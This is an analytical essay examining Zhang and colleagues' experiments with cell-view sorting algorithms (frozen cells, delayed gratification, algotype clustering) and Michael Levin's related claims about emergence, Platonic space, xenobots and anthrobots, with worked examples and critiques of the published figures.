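In bubble sort, cells swap only with their neighbours, so no cell can get past an immovable one, and the cells on each side of it sort themselves separately. In the list 5, 6, 4, 1, 2, 3, with the 4 immovable, the 5 and 6 are already in order, and so are the 1, 2 and 3. No cell can move, although the 5 and 6 belong on the right and the 1 and 2 belong on the left. The list is left with two errors, one on each side of the 4.

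The same reasoning predicts the reported average numbers of errors. If L cells lie to the left of an immovable frozen cell, the largest of them ends up next to it after sorting. This produces an error unless the frozen cell is larger than all of them, so the chance of an error is L/(L + 1). Averaged over every possible position of the frozen cell, this is 0.948. The right side gives the same figure, so the predicted total is 1.90, and Zhang and colleagues report 1.91. For two and three immovable cells, the predicted averages are 3.67 and 5.35, and the reported averages are 3.72 and 5.37.

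An error count of two in a list of 100 misses most of the remaining disorder. With one immovable cell in a random place, bubble sort removes an average of 1,617 inversions (pairs of cells in the wrong order) and leaves 858, over a third of the original number. The list looks 98% sorted because nearly every cell is in order relative to its neighbour, but a great many cells are on the wrong side of the immovable one.

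Local control cannot explain any advantage here either, because a central program that kept making passes through the list until no swap was possible would end with the same two sorted stretches. If the central version made more errors with immovable cells, it must have stopped sooner or followed a different procedure.

Local control has a clearer advantage with movable frozen cells. When two neighbours are in the wrong order, either can start the swap, so the pair stays wrong only if both are frozen. That is why bubble sort made no errors with one movable frozen cell.

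However, the other two figures in that row are too high for the published rules. Two frozen cells can never pass each other, since neither starts a swap. If they begin in the wrong order, the healthy cells between them move out of the way and leave them side by side as a single error; otherwise there is no error. Two random cells are in the wrong order half the time, so the average should be 0.5, and for three frozen cells it should be 1. Zhang and colleagues report 0.8 and 2.64, and the second figure is above even the maximum of two errors that a finished list with three frozen cells could have. Perhaps some runs stopped before finishing, or the program differed from its description.

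Permanent damage is also a much harsher test than occasional failure. *A Randomised Approach to Distributed Sorting* (2025) describes an algorithm that tolerates unreliable steps without detecting which ones succeeded. Cell-view bubble sort could do the same if its swaps failed only occasionally, because two cells left in the wrong order would try to swap again. Zhang and colleagues suggest studying cells that unfreeze after enough nudges from their neighbours. In bubble sort, such cells would delay the result but not change it.

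### When progress looks like retreat

Zhang and colleagues were most interested in delayed gratification, in which the list temporarily becomes less ordered and then gains more order than it lost. In the conversation with Friston, Levin said that a list with broken cells will unsort itself a little "in its effort to then go around the defect". If so, the list would come close to passing James's test of intelligence.

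Order does fall temporarily, and four numbers are enough to show it. Start with 2, 4, 1, 3 and let cell-view bubble sort run:

| List | Errors (out-of-order neighbours) | Inversions |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 1, 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 4, 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 0 |

The first swap puts 4 and 1 in the right order, but it also moves the 1 next to the 2 and the 4 next to the 3, and both new pairs are out of order. The number of errors rises from one to two, so the list has moved away from its goal by Zhang and colleagues' measure, although it has moved closer when measured by inversions, which fall from three to two.

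Swapping an out-of-order pair adds an error when the numbers on both sides of the pair lie between its two values, as 2 and 3 lie between 1 and 4. In a fresh random list, this is true of one in six out-of-order pairs away from the ends. A third of the possible swaps there leave the number of errors unchanged, and half reduce it. Bubble sort and insertion sort therefore backtrack often when backtracking is measured by errors, even with no frozen cells, but they never backtrack when it is measured by inversions, with or without frozen cells.

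A commenter on Hacker News (2025) notes that programmers usually measure the progress of a sort by its inversions. The error count is based on neighbours instead, which suits Zhang and colleagues' purpose of modelling tissues. They suppose that a tissue stops rearranging itself once it has the expected neighbours.

If the argument from inversions ruled out delayed gratification in the list, a similar argument would rule it out in a dog that walks around a fence to reach food. The dog's straight-line distance from the food rises at first, but the number of steps it still has to take falls throughout. The number of inversions is likewise the number of neighbour swaps still needed to sort the list. Any efficient detour steadily reduces the number of moves remaining.

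The reply fails because the dog and the cell are guided by different things. The dog can see and smell the food through the fence, and would get stuck there if it always moved towards the food. To go round, it has to give up the direct approach. A cell in bubble sort looks only at its neighbours and swaps whenever that puts a pair in order. It has no access to the list's error count, so it gives nothing up when that count rises. Zhang and colleagues write that strategies which purely minimise error, like James's magnets, cannot make such detours. Yet bubble sort purely minimises inversions, and when it meets an immovable cell it stops there, much as the iron filings stop at the card.

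### Does damage cause more backtracking?

Zhang and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They point out that something moving at random will also retreat from its goal now and then, so retreat alone is not evidence of a strategy. It has to happen particularly when there is an obstacle. They therefore compared lists with different numbers of frozen cells, using this index for each dip in order:

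delayed gratification = (later rise − fall)/fall

In the example, the list loses one point of order and then gains two, so the index is (2 − 1)/1 = 1. (A chart caption in the study describes the index as the rise divided by the fall. But the values reported for bubble sort are well below 1, and by that formula the lists would have lost more order in their dips than they regained.)

| Frozen cells | Bubble | Insertion |
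|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 1.1 |
| One | 0.29 | 1.13 |
| Two | 0.32 | 1.15 |
| Three | 0.37 | 1.19 |

The index rises steadily for both algorithms, by about half for bubble sort and by 8% for insertion sort. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these algorithms backtrack more when they meet defective cells, and that this depends on the context. They find this remarkable because the rules contain no randomness and no instruction for dealing with a cell that fails to move.

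This is their best evidence, and it answers the comparison with random movement. If the dips were only noise, there would be no obvious reason for the index to depend on damage. But the index measures how large the recovery is compared with the dip, not how much a list backtracks, so a list could have twice as many dips and the same average index.

The average can even rise because there are fewer dips. Suppose that each dip lowers order by one point. The index for a dip is then the net gain from it, and the net gains from all the dips add up to the total improvement from the first dip to the end. An undamaged random list starts with about 50 errors and ends with none, so an average gain of 0.24 would mean roughly 200 dips. A list with three immovable cells improves by less, since it ends with about five errors, and an average of 0.37 would mean only about 120. These numbers are only illustrative,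 since real dips vary in size. Counting the dips directly would show whether damaged cells lead to more backtracking or less.

If the frozen cells were immovable, there is reason to expect the index to rise, because they split the list into shorter ones, and short lists can have a high index without any damage. In an undamaged list of four, the number of errors can rise only from one to two before falling to zero, so every dip has an index of exactly 1, ignoring swaps that leave the number of errors unchanged. The average for an undamaged list of 100 was 0.24. The change with damage may reflect only the length of the stretches that the frozen cells leave.

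To test this, researchers could run undamaged lists of the same lengths as those stretches. If the index were just as high, the frozen cells would matter only because they shorten the list. If it were lower, the barrier would have some other effect that needed explaining. Either way, a cell in bubble sort still could not get past the barrier, so the extra backtracking could not be a way round it.

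### Selection sort does get past the obstacle

Selection sort needs separate treatment because its cells can jump over one another. Zhang and colleagues illustrate delayed gratification with such a case, where a cell with the value 3 cannot move into third place because a frozen cell occupies it. The 3 swaps into fourth place instead, which makes the list less sorted until two other cells swap.

The list that defeated bubble sort shows how this works. The 4 is again immovable and stands in third place:

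| Latest move | List | Errors | Inversions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5, 6, 4, 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 11 |
| 1 takes first place | 1, 6, 4, 5, 2, 3 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 takes second place | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 fails to take third place and takes fourth | 1, 2, 4, 3, 6, 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 takes fifth place | 1, 2, 4, 3, 5, 6 | 1 | 1 |

The healthy cells end up in the right order on both sides of the obstacle, and only the 4 is out of place. A single misplaced cell in an otherwise sorted list always causes exactly one error, which explains why Zhang and colleagues found about one error for each immovable cell. Selection sort and bubble sort differ much more in inversions than in their reported error counts of 1.0 and 1.91. With one immovable cell in a list of 100, selection sort should leave about 33 inversions on average, while bubble sort leaves 858.

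Selection sort does go around the obstacle, and the 3 reaches its place among the others by a second route when the first is blocked. This is closer to James's test than anything bubble sort does. But the second route comes from the algorithm's ordinary rule, which is that a cell tries the next place along if a smaller number already occupies its target place. The program presumably treats a failed swap with a frozen cell the same way. The rule was written for lists without damaged cells and happens to help when there are some. The cell always has the same single alternative and would try it whatever the obstacle was.

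Selection sort also never backtracks when progress is measured by inversions. Each number's target position starts at the left end and moves right only when a smaller number occupies it, so each swap moves a smaller number left past a larger one. This removes at least one inversion, plus two more for every number that lies between the pair in both position and value. The dip in the table, when the 3 takes fourth place instead of third, appears only in the error column.

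Selection sort is less robust when the frozen cells are movable. Another cell can move a frozen cell out of its place, perhaps far along the list, and the frozen cell cannot start the swap that would bring it back. Bubble sort does better because its healthy cells move a frozen cell along one step at a time. Which algorithm tolerates damage better therefore depends on the kind of frozen cell, and a test with only one kind would have given a misleading ranking.

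Selection sort had the highest delayed gratification index of the three algorithms, but its index showed no clear trend as the number of frozen cells rose, and its central version scored higher than its cell-view version. Its backtracking does not count as a response to obstacles by Zhang and colleagues' own standard. The index did rise with damage in bubble sort, whose cells, unlike those in selection sort, cannot get past an immovable cell.

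## Sorting algorithms: clustering in mixed lists

When each number follows its own sorting rule, different numbers in a list can follow different rules. Zhang and colleagues built mixed lists in which a program randomly assigned each of 100 cells a sorting rule and kept it fixed. They call a cell's rule its algotype. They compare these lists to chimeras, animals that contain cells from two sources. Levin's example, in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Michael Levin*, is a mixture of frog and axolotl, a kind of salamander. Young axolotls have legs and tadpoles don't, and he says nobody can predict from the two genomes whether the mixture will have legs.

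Every mixed list sorted itself completely. The mix of bubble and insertion sort took 2,476 swaps on average, almost exactly the 2,475 expected from the number of inversions. Selection cells can jump, so mixes with them took fewer swaps, 1,741 with bubble sort and 1,535 with insertion sort. Zhang and colleagues say that a mix is about as efficient as the average of its two rules. That is nearly right for the bubble and selection mix, but the insertion and selection mix needed 14% fewer swaps than the average.

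They then measured how often neighbouring cells have the same algotype, which has nothing to do with sorting. In the middle of the sort, neighbours shared an algotype more often than expected by chance.

### Why clustering starts and ends at chance

With two algotypes assigned at random, about half of all neighbouring pairs should have the same algotype at the start. The same is true at the end. A sorted list always runs from 1 to 100, so cells 37 and 38 end up side by side whatever rules they follow. Whether they match depends on the algotypes the program randomly assigned them before the first swap. The sort therefore can't change the final share of matching pairs, which averages one half over many lists.

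In between, the share is free to vary. As a control, Zhang and colleagues also ran lists in which the two labels stood for the same rule, so that the labels made no difference to how a cell moved. These are the highest shares they report:

| Mix | Peak with different rules | Peak in control | How far through the sort the mixed list peaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble and selection | 0.72 | 0.65 | 42% |
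| Selection and insertion | 0.69 | 0.57 | 19% |
| Bubble and insertion | 0.65 | 0.61 | 21% |
| All three | 0.62 | Not reported | 22% |

Levin usually compares the peaks with the starting value of 50%. The controls are a better comparison, and they make the effect look much smaller.

### How much of the peak is chance?

It may seem odd that meaningless labels could reach 0.65. Part of the explanation is that a peak is the highest of many readings. A list of 100 cells has 99 neighbouring pairs. If each pair matches with probability one half, the share of matching pairs has a standard deviation of

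√(0.5 × 0.5/99) ≈ 0.05

A single reading will therefore often be 0.45 or 0.55. Sorting keeps rearranging the neighbours, so the share has many chances to be high. The highest of 30 independent readings would average about 0.60. Thirty is a reasonable guess for the number of independent readings in a sort of this length, so a peak near 0.6 could occur without any clustering.

This holds if the researchers found the peak of each run and then averaged the peaks. If they had averaged the 100 runs first, the ups and downs would have mostly cancelled and the controls would have peaked at about 0.51. One of the study's chart captions describes curves like this, with the control flat at 50% and the mixed lists peaking at 60%. The two sets of figures are compatible if the text averages the peaks of single runs and the chart shows the average of all runs. In that case, the mixed lists peak at about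 ten more matching pairs out of 99 than the controls, a real but modest effect.

The controls also differ from one another more than the lengths of the sorts would explain. A longer sort gives the share more chances to reach a high value, but a peak of 0.57 corresponds to about 8 independent readings and a peak of 0.65 to about 400, while the sorts differ in length by little more than a factor of two. If the highest control were the baseline for every mix, the two mixes with selection sort would still show clustering, but the mix of bubble and insertion sort would not.

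The written definition of the measure also doesn't match the reported starting value. Zhang and colleagues define the measure as the percentage of cells whose neighbours are all of the same algotype. Most cells have two neighbours, and the probability that both match is a quarter, so by this definition the lists would start near 0.25. The reported 0.5 fits the share of neighbouring pairs that match, which is roughly how the chart caption describes the measure.

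In the list with all three algotypes, only a third of the pairs should match at the start, but Zhang and colleagues report that clustering began at 0.5 in all cases. If it began at 0.33 in this list, the rise to a peak of 0.62 would be by far the largest in the experiment. They published their code, so anyone could settle this by running it and plotting each list separately. No independent replication seems to have appeared by late 2026.

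### Fast cells and slow cells

Zhang and colleagues write that nobody could have predicted the clustering, because none of the rules refers to algotypes. But a rule can sort by a property without referring to it. A sieve sorts only by size, yet it will separate blue beads from red ones if the blue beads are larger. Similarly, a cell's algotype affects how it moves, which affects which cells end up next to it.

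The researchers' own first hypothesis works in this way. Cells with a more efficient rule reach their places early and stand together there, until the slower cells arrive and split them up. A list of six is enough to show it. Here S marks a selection cell and B a bubble cell, and the selection cells happen to move first:

| Latest move | List | Matching pairs out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5B, 2S, 6B, 3B, 1S, 4S | 2 |
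| 1 takes first place | 1S, 2S, 6B, 3B, 5B, 4S | 3 |
| 4 takes third place | 1S, 2S, 4S, 3B, 5B, 6B | 4 |
| 3 swaps with 4 | 1S, 2S, 3B, 4S, 5B, 6B | 2 |

This list starts and ends with two matching pairs, the average expected by chance with three cells of each type. Partway through the sort, the selection cells have jumped to the left end and pushed the bubble cells to the right. The 4 stays in third place only until the 3, which moves one step at a time, gets there and breaks up both groups.

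Runners who start a long race in random order also end up beside others of about the same speed, without looking for them. If the organisers then seat everyone alphabetically at dinner, the groups disappear.

### Lists with repeated values

To test the hypothesis, Zhang and colleagues filled lists with ten copies of each number from 1 to 10. A sorted list can have its ten fives in any order, so sorting no longer has to separate cells of the same algotype. In the two mixes with selection sort, clustering rose and stayed high, reaching its highest values (0.69 with bubble and 0.71 with insertion) at the end. In the mix of bubble and insertion, it peaked at 0.63 when the sort was 13% complete. The researchers thought this supported the speed hypothesis, because selection sort needs far fewer swaps than the other two rules, which need about the same number.

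The result fits, but clustering in the bubble and insertion mix had to end at chance level whatever its cause. Both rules swap neighbours only when one is strictly larger than the other, so equal values, such as two fives, can never pass each other. They finish in their original left-to-right order, and their algotypes were assigned at random.

A selection cell can jump over a cell of equal value. Take the list 7, 5, 5, where the first 5 is a bubble cell and the second is a selection cell. The selection cell swaps with the 7 and lands to the left of the other 5. If this always happened, each block of ten equal numbers would consist of selection cells followed by bubble cells. Eight of the nine neighboring pairs inside each block would match, and none of the nine pairs where two blocks meet would, so the share of matching pairs would be 80/99, or 0.81. The reported 0.69 is more than halfway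 from 0.5 to that value. The lasting clusters therefore probably result from the selection cells' jumps.

Levin gives these runs a different meaning. In one conversation on Thoughtforms Life Podcast he said that cells cluster "even more" when repeated numbers remove the pressure to separate, and he took this as a measure of how strong the tendency is. The published peaks don't support him. They fell from 0.72 to 0.69 for bubble and selection, fell from 0.65 to 0.63 for bubble and insertion, and rose only from 0.69 to 0.71 for selection and insertion. What clearly increased was the clustering left at the end, in the two mixes where it could survive. (The study also gives final averages of 0.65 and 0.7 for those two mixes and says that both exceed the peaks without repeated values, but 0.65 is lower than 0.72.)

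### Two rules with the same number of swaps

The speed hypothesis is harder to reconcile with the results for mixed bubble and insertion lists in which the numbers are all different. The two rules need the same number of swaps, so neither type should get ahead of the other. Yet clustering peaked at 0.65 in the mixed lists, compared with 0.61 in the controls. The gap is small, but with 100 runs of each, it is about seven standard errors, assuming that the mixed lists varied as much as the controls did.

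Cells of the same type may cluster because the two types move at different times. A bubble cell can swap from the start, while an insertion cell has to wait until everything on its left is in order. Suppose a stretch in the middle of the list reads 7, 8, 2, where the 8 is a bubble cell and the others are insertion cells. The 8 swaps with the 2, which puts the two insertion cells side by side. They are in the wrong order, but the 7 can't start a swap to its right, and the 2 has to wait until the left part of the list is in order. If the 7 had been a bubble cell, it would have swapped with the 2 at once.

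Insertion cells may therefore get stuck behind one another early on and separate once the ordered stretch on the left reaches them. That would fit a peak about a fifth of the way through. Counting these stuck pairs would show whether there are enough to account for the gap.

A more general test would give every cell the same rule but let half of them act twice as often. If the fast and slow cells clustered by speed, a difference in speed alone would be enough to produce clustering. Zhang and colleagues' control used one rule at one speed, so it can't separate the effect of speed from the effect of the rule.

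### Cells with opposite goals

In the last version of the experiment, the two algotypes sorted in opposite directions. At the start, about 50% of the cells in each list were in increasing order.

| Sorts upwards | Sorts downwards | Final share in increasing order |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Bubble | 42.5% |
| Bubble | Insertion | 73.7% |
| Insertion | Selection | 38.3% |

Neither side ever won completely. Bubble sort did better than both of its opponents, and selection sort did better than insertion sort. Insertion sort's last place is unsurprising, because an insertion cell waits for everything on its left to be in its preferred order, and here half the cells are working against that order.

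Zhang and colleagues describe the outcome in two ways. In their discussion, they write that individual cells can keep moving while the list as a whole stays about the same, as a body replaces its molecules and keeps its shape. In a chart caption, they write that the list reaches a point after which nothing changes. The program ended a run when the order had stayed constant for several steps, which could happen in either case.

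Clustering ended above its starting level in all three mixes. Their final order isn't fixed in advance, so a cell's algotype can affect where it ends up.

Zhang and colleagues use their mixed lists to make a prediction about flatworms, whose species regrow heads of different shapes. They expect that mixing the stem cells of two species in one worm would produce islands of tissue, each with the identity of one species, even if the two kinds of cell don't differ in the molecules that make cells stick together. The runs with opposed directions are the best model for such a worm, since its cells would be working toward different head shapes. In the ordinary mixed lists, the islands always dissolve. A test on real worms would have to rule out differences in stickiness, because cells that stick best to their own kind would form islands anyway.

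### Is clustering a goal?

Levin treats the clustering as more than a side effect. He said it felt like uncovering "hidden motivations" in the list's behaviour, in the same conversation with the neuropsychologist Mark Solms on Thoughtforms Life Podcast. On this view, the list has an explicit goal that programmers wrote into it and an intrinsic goal that is not written anywhere. Zhang and colleagues even say that the clustering can "aim for a specific parameter value", such as 0.69.

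The sorted order is a goal in the minimal sense, but the clustering isn't, because its final level depends on which algorithm the experimenter assigns to each number. If every odd number is a bubble cell and every even number is a selection cell, the sorted list will have no matching neighbors. If the numbers from 1 to 50 are bubble cells and the rest are selection cells, 98 of the 99 neighboring pairs will match.

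Levin could answer that sorting suppresses the second goal in these lists, and that repeated values allow it to appear. But in the mix of bubble and insertion, equal numbers keep their original order, so an experimenter can again choose the final share. The answer is less obvious for the mixes with selection sort. Zhang and colleagues report only random starts, but one could start some lists with the algotypes completely separated and others with them alternating within each value, then see whether both kinds finish near 0.69. If they did, and returned there after someone rearranged the equal numbers, the clustering could fairly be called a goal in the minimal sense.

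Levin and Solms each suggested that cells might benefit from clustering because a neighbour with the same rule is more predictable, so a cell that stays near its own kind is surprised less often. Levin said that his group was testing whether cells have to spend time together before they recognise each other. It is hard to see how bubble cells could do so. A bubble cell compares its number with its neighbours' numbers, perhaps swaps, and keeps no record of what happened, so it cannot find one neighbour more predictable than another. Levin agrees that nothing in the code makes predictions and describes the whole effect as emergent. But then saying that clustered cells are surprised less often restates the clustering without explaining it.

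Karl Friston, whose theory describes self-organising systems as if they were reducing surprise, was more guarded. He told Levin and Goldstein on the Thoughtforms Life Podcast that it can be useful to describe the numbers as making inferences about their neighbours. Purposes come in, he said, "but only in conversation", and the mechanics works without them. He also suggested adding noise to the numbers to see whether the clustering could be sustained. That would be informative because a list that never finished sorting would never have to break up its clusters.

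Goldstein also suggested that the list as a whole might be shortening its own description. Specifying 100 random algotypes takes 100 yes-or-no answers. If 69% of neighbouring pairs match, about 89 answers are enough on average, because long runs can be described together. This saving disappears by the end of the sort. Over the same period, the answers needed to describe the order of the numbers fall from about 525 to zero, because the sorted order is already known. Any simplification therefore comes mainly from ordering the numbers, which is what the rules were written to do.

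### Schelling's model of segregation

Around 1970, the economist Thomas Schelling developed the best-known model of how groups can separate without anyone planning it. People from two groups live on a line or a grid, and each person moves if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. Even when everyone would be content in a mixed neighbourhood, these moves often produce much stronger segregation than anyone wanted.

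No individual in either model is trying to produce the pattern. Schelling's people can tell which group their neighbours belong to, and they act on a mild preference about it, which an observer who looked only at the map would overestimate. The sorting cells can't detect their neighbours' group, which makes their clustering look more mysterious at first but also makes it weaker evidence of a preference. The cells have no such preference, so an observer who inferred one from the clusters would be making a larger mistake of the same kind.

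Segregation lasts in Schelling's model because people stop moving once they have enough neighbours of their own group. Nothing similar holds a cluster together in a list of different numbers, since a bubble cell next to another bubble cell is as likely to move as any other.

### "Free compute" and language models

The forum user vladiim reports that Levin describes the clustering as "free compute". Levin spoke on the Lex Fridman Podcast of "free lunches", which he thinks come to even simple programs from a space of non-physical patterns. Both phrases refer to the system doing something extra that nobody programmed, without additional computation.

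The clustering takes no extra swaps, because the mix of bubble and insertion sort makes exactly as many swaps as the list has inversions. It is less clear that the clustering computes anything. The intermediate pattern of algotypes isn't the answer to any question that anyone has asked, and it is gone by the time the list is sorted. A falling stone also traces a curve without extra work, so the lack of extra swaps doesn't make the clustering a computation. Before calling it one, we would want to name its input and output and show that somebody could use the result.

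Levin extends the argument to artificial intelligence. He told the same podcast that the most interesting things such systems do may happen "in spite of the algorithm", in the gaps between what it forces them to do. Because people force language models to produce language, he said, watching the language "may be a total red herring". He thinks researchers should ask what else the models are doing, which he believes people are bad at noticing.

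Looking for behaviour that nobody trained a model to have is sensible, but the sorting lists don't support the phrase "in spite of". Zhang and colleagues write that everything in their lists is a consequence of the rules, and the selection cells cluster because of how their rule makes them jump. The lists also give no reason to think that a side effect matters more than the main task. Someone who ignored the sorting and watched only the algotypes would miss nearly everything the list does. To apply the idea to a language model, researchers would have to say what they were measuring and what chance alone would produce. The controls in the sorting study show how misleading a comparison can be without that chance baseline.

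### Did the researchers change the subject?

The best-known objection comes from Brett Hall, host of the podcast ToKCast. In *Ep 259*, Hall (2026) called the study quite a departure from Levin's interesting work on worms and put "Bait and Switch" in the episode's title. After hearing Hall, vladiim objected that cell-view sorting is no longer the original algorithm.

This objection is stronger for clustering than it was for backtracking. A textbook sort can encounter a damaged cell, but it can't produce clusters of algotypes, because a single program moves all the numbers and they have no algotypes. Clustering first became possible when Zhang and colleagues built the mixed lists, so computer scientists did not overlook it in bubble sort for 60 years, though Levin gives that impression when he stresses how long people have studied these algorithms.

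Levin can partly answer this, because the new system is as transparent as the old one and its programmers still did not foresee what it would do. That is enough to support his more modest claim that knowing the parts of a system doesn't reveal what the whole will do. But as vladiim points out, John Conway's Game of Life showed this in 1970, with a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple local rules. Levin replies to such comparisons that his lists show competencies and not just complexity. He may have a case with backtracking, where there is at least a problem to solve. But clustering solves no problem for the list and produces no state that the list maintains, so it is hard to see what it is a competency at.

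Agents with different local rules don't always separate, so the critics overstate their case when vladiim says that they "of course" will because that is what such models do. *Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, an unofficial web page that animates the study, has two kinds of bubble cell, one sorting upwards and the other downwards. Whenever two cells of different kinds meet, exactly one cell's rule calls for a swap, and after the swap the other cell's rule calls for reversing it. Swaps between cells of the same kind don't change the pattern of kinds. If every mismatched pair is equally likely to swap next, the two kinds shuffle at random, and on average the share of matching pairs stays at chance.

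Whether a mixed list clusters depends on the particular rules, and someone has to work through them or run the program to find out.

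## Where unpredicted behaviour comes from

Zhang and colleagues did not foresee the clustering in their mixed lists, and nobody designed frog skin cells to swim around a dish on their own. Levin thinks such surprises have a common source outside the physical world. He puts forward three hypotheses in *Ingressing Minds* (*Philosophies*, September 2026). The first is that non-physical patterns range from fixed mathematical truths to active patterns that are kinds of mind. The second is that minds are related to bodies as mathematical facts are related to physics. The third is that these patterns are not limited to living things, so machines can get "free lunches" from them too.

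Levin calls the whole collection of patterns Platonic space, after Plato's theory that perfect forms exist independently of the things that resemble them. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 474*, quotes Levin's description of bodies as "interfaces" through which the patterns enter the physical world. Unlike Plato, Levin doubts that the patterns are eternal or unchanging. In Thoughtforms Life's *Conversation with David Resnik 1*, he said the name has drawbacks because it makes people think of things he does not mean.

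### The argument from mathematics

Levin, in *Platonic Space*, a 17-minute talk, gives the argument in steps, and he wrote out a similar version in *A short argument on Platonic Space* (2026). Together they come to this:

1. Some facts are not physical. Physics cannot tell anyone why e, the base of natural logarithms, is about 2.718, and different constants of nature at the Big Bang would not have changed it.
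2. People discover these facts and do not choose them. Anyone who starts from a few assumptions about sets eventually arrives at the same value of e.
3. Such facts help to explain physical events, but nothing physical can change them.
4. Physicalism, the view that everything is physical, is therefore false.
5. The facts form an ordered space, so understanding one helps researchers find the next.
6. This space may also contain patterns too active for mathematics to describe, which behave like minds.
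7. Living tissue may not be the only material that gives these patterns a way in, so simple machines are worth testing.

Levin considers the existence and influence of non-physical facts "pretty hard to argue with". He says he cannot prove that they form an ordered space, but prefers to assume so because this leads to research. He presents the claims about minds and machines as scepticism, arguing that nobody is entitled to assume the opposite without doing experiments.

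One of his examples is the cicadas that emerge every 13 or 17 years. On one hypothesis, prime-numbered cycles help them avoid predators whose numbers peak regularly. A 12-year cicada that once emerged during the peak of a 4-year predator would meet a peak every time afterwards, while a 13-year cicada would meet one only every 52 years. If the hypothesis is right, a fact about prime numbers helps to explain the length of the cicadas' cycles, but the cause was predation rather than the number itself. Predators ate the cicadas that emerged in bad years, and the others left more offspring.

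Levin partly allows for this. When he says that causality flows from mathematics to the physical world, he means that anyone who wants to explain or control physical things has to take the mathematics into account, not that one event brings about a later one. In *A Platonic Space background for questions in consciousness*, he also appeals to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's test, that A causes B if changing A would have changed B. It is hard to see how to apply this test to e, which Levin says nobody can change.

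A physicalist about minds can accept most of the argument if causality is meant in this weak sense. The philosopher W. V. Quine, for instance, believed that sets exist and also held a physicalist view of the mind. Levin acknowledges a "huge debate" over whether people discover mathematics or make it. Even if they discover it, that would show that there are mathematical truths to discover, but it wouldn't show anything about minds.

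Levin's comparison of his patterns with mathematical facts, such as the value of e, gives them less support the more mind-like they are, so it breaks down where he needs it most. Mathematical facts seem independent of the physical world because nothing that happens in it can change them, whereas a mind that learns is changed by what happens there. Levin says that his patterns may change, and he wonders why they seem "eager" to come through their interfaces, a question that doesn't arise for prime numbers.

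### Five cells in the Game of Life

Conway's Game of Life shows how much can come from rules alone. Every square of an endless grid is alive or empty and has eight neighbours. At each step, all the squares update together. A live square survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies. An empty square comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive.

The R-pentomino is a pattern of five live cells. These are its first two steps, with # for a live cell:

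```
Start     Step 1    Step 2

....      ....      ..#.
..##      .###      .##.
.##.      .#..      #..#
..#.      .##.      .##.
```

In the first step, the centre cell has four live neighbours and dies. The empty squares directly above and below the left-hand cell have three each, so they come alive. Every later step can be worked out by hand in the same way. Martin Gardner, who introduced the game to the public in 1970, reported that Conway had followed the R-pentomino for 460 steps and still did not know how it would end. It settles after 1,103 steps, with 116 live cells. Thirty of these belong to six gliders, five-cell shapes that travel diagonally across the grid forever, and the rest stay still or blink.

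In 1997, the philosopher Mark Bedau used the Game of Life to explain what he called weak emergence. A large-scale feature of a system is weakly emergent if it follows from the rules for the parts and the conditions they meet, but we can derive it only by simulating the system. The six gliders seem to qualify, because they follow from the rules but nobody has a formula that gives their number without going through the steps. Mathematicians have proved that no general method can predict the fate of every pattern, because one can build a working computer inside the game. That proof does not rule out a shortcut for this particular pattern.

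Levin dismisses emergence as a word that "just means surprise". People do use it that way, but under Bedau's definition a behaviour is emergent if it can be found only by working through the steps, whether or not it surprises anyone. Someone who has watched the R-pentomino a hundred times expects its six gliders, but still knows about them only because a person or a computer worked through those steps.

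Levin's better objection is that calling the gliders emergent does not help anyone predict what a different pattern will do. Science is then left with a catalogue of unconnected facts, which he finds "mysterian and pessimistic". In *Symposium on the Platonic Space*, Levin (2025) hoped that a series of talks would find something more fruitful. But physicalists look for order in such facts too. For example, anyone who counts the inversions in a list can predict how many swaps bubble sort will make without running the program. That number follows mathematically from the rules, and it seems mysterious only until somebody does the mathematics. Nobody can tell beforehand which surprises will have such a shortcut.

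Levin also says that builders get "more than you put in". This is true of the number of cells, since five become 116. But the final pattern contains no information beyond the five starting cells, the rules and the number of steps, 1,103. Anyone given those could reproduce the whole pattern, although they would have to do a good deal of work running the rules.

### Xenobots and anthrobots

Levin's living examples did not exist until researchers made them. In 2020 a team from Tufts, Harvard and the University of Vermont shaped the first xenobots from the skin and heart cells of frog embryos. Later xenobots swim with cilia, the beating hairs that *Stentor* uses to feed, and sweep loose cells into piles that grow into new xenobots. Anthrobots followed in 2023. They are made from genetically unaltered adult human airway cells and measure between 30 and 500 micrometres. When researchers placed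 clusters of anthrobots on damaged nerve tissue in a dish, the tissue grew where it was damaged.

Natural selection shaped frogs and people, but it never favoured one xenobot over another. In Thoughtforms Life's *Platonic Space Discussion 3*, Levin therefore challenged biologists to say when the "computational cost" of designing such constructs was incurred. Part of the answer for the first xenobots is that selection took place inside a computer. According to the magazine Grow by Ginkgo, their makers designed them with an evolutionary algorithm, a program that tries many designs and keeps the best. For constructs that assemble themselves, the question rests on the assumption that somebody or something had to design them. Nobody designed the R-pentomino's six gliders, and the only computation needed to produce them was running the steps.

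Xenobot cells still contain frog DNA and still do things that frog cells do, although Grow by Ginkgo also described xenobots as "wholly liberated from constraints of frog DNA". Cilia on a frog embryo's skin push fluid over the surface, much as cilia in the human airway move mucus. The fluid moves because the tissue is held in place. Xenobots use the same inherited ability in a new setting. Each is a loose ball of these frog cells floating in a dish, so the ball moves when its cilia push against the fluid.

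The usual behaviour of frog cells may explain even how xenobots copy themselves. Loose cells from a frog embryo tend to stick together and grow cilia, which is how researchers make self-assembling xenobots. A swimming xenobot pushes such cells into a pile, the one step they could not do themselves. The effect of anthrobots on nerve tissue is harder to explain by what airway cells usually do. Anthrobots may release substances that encourage growth. Experimenters could test this by treating damaged tissue with fluid in which anthrobots had lived, without the anthrobots.

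### The reaction in 2026

In *Platonic space*, Levin (2025) had called his ideas speculative and "very much in flux". He sounded more committed when he announced the *Philosophies* paper on X, writing "I've placed my bets" and saying that none of his many unpopular positions had generated as much pushback. Quanta Magazine's *Does Behavior Emerge From Beyond the Physical World?* (November 30, 2026) opens with that post.

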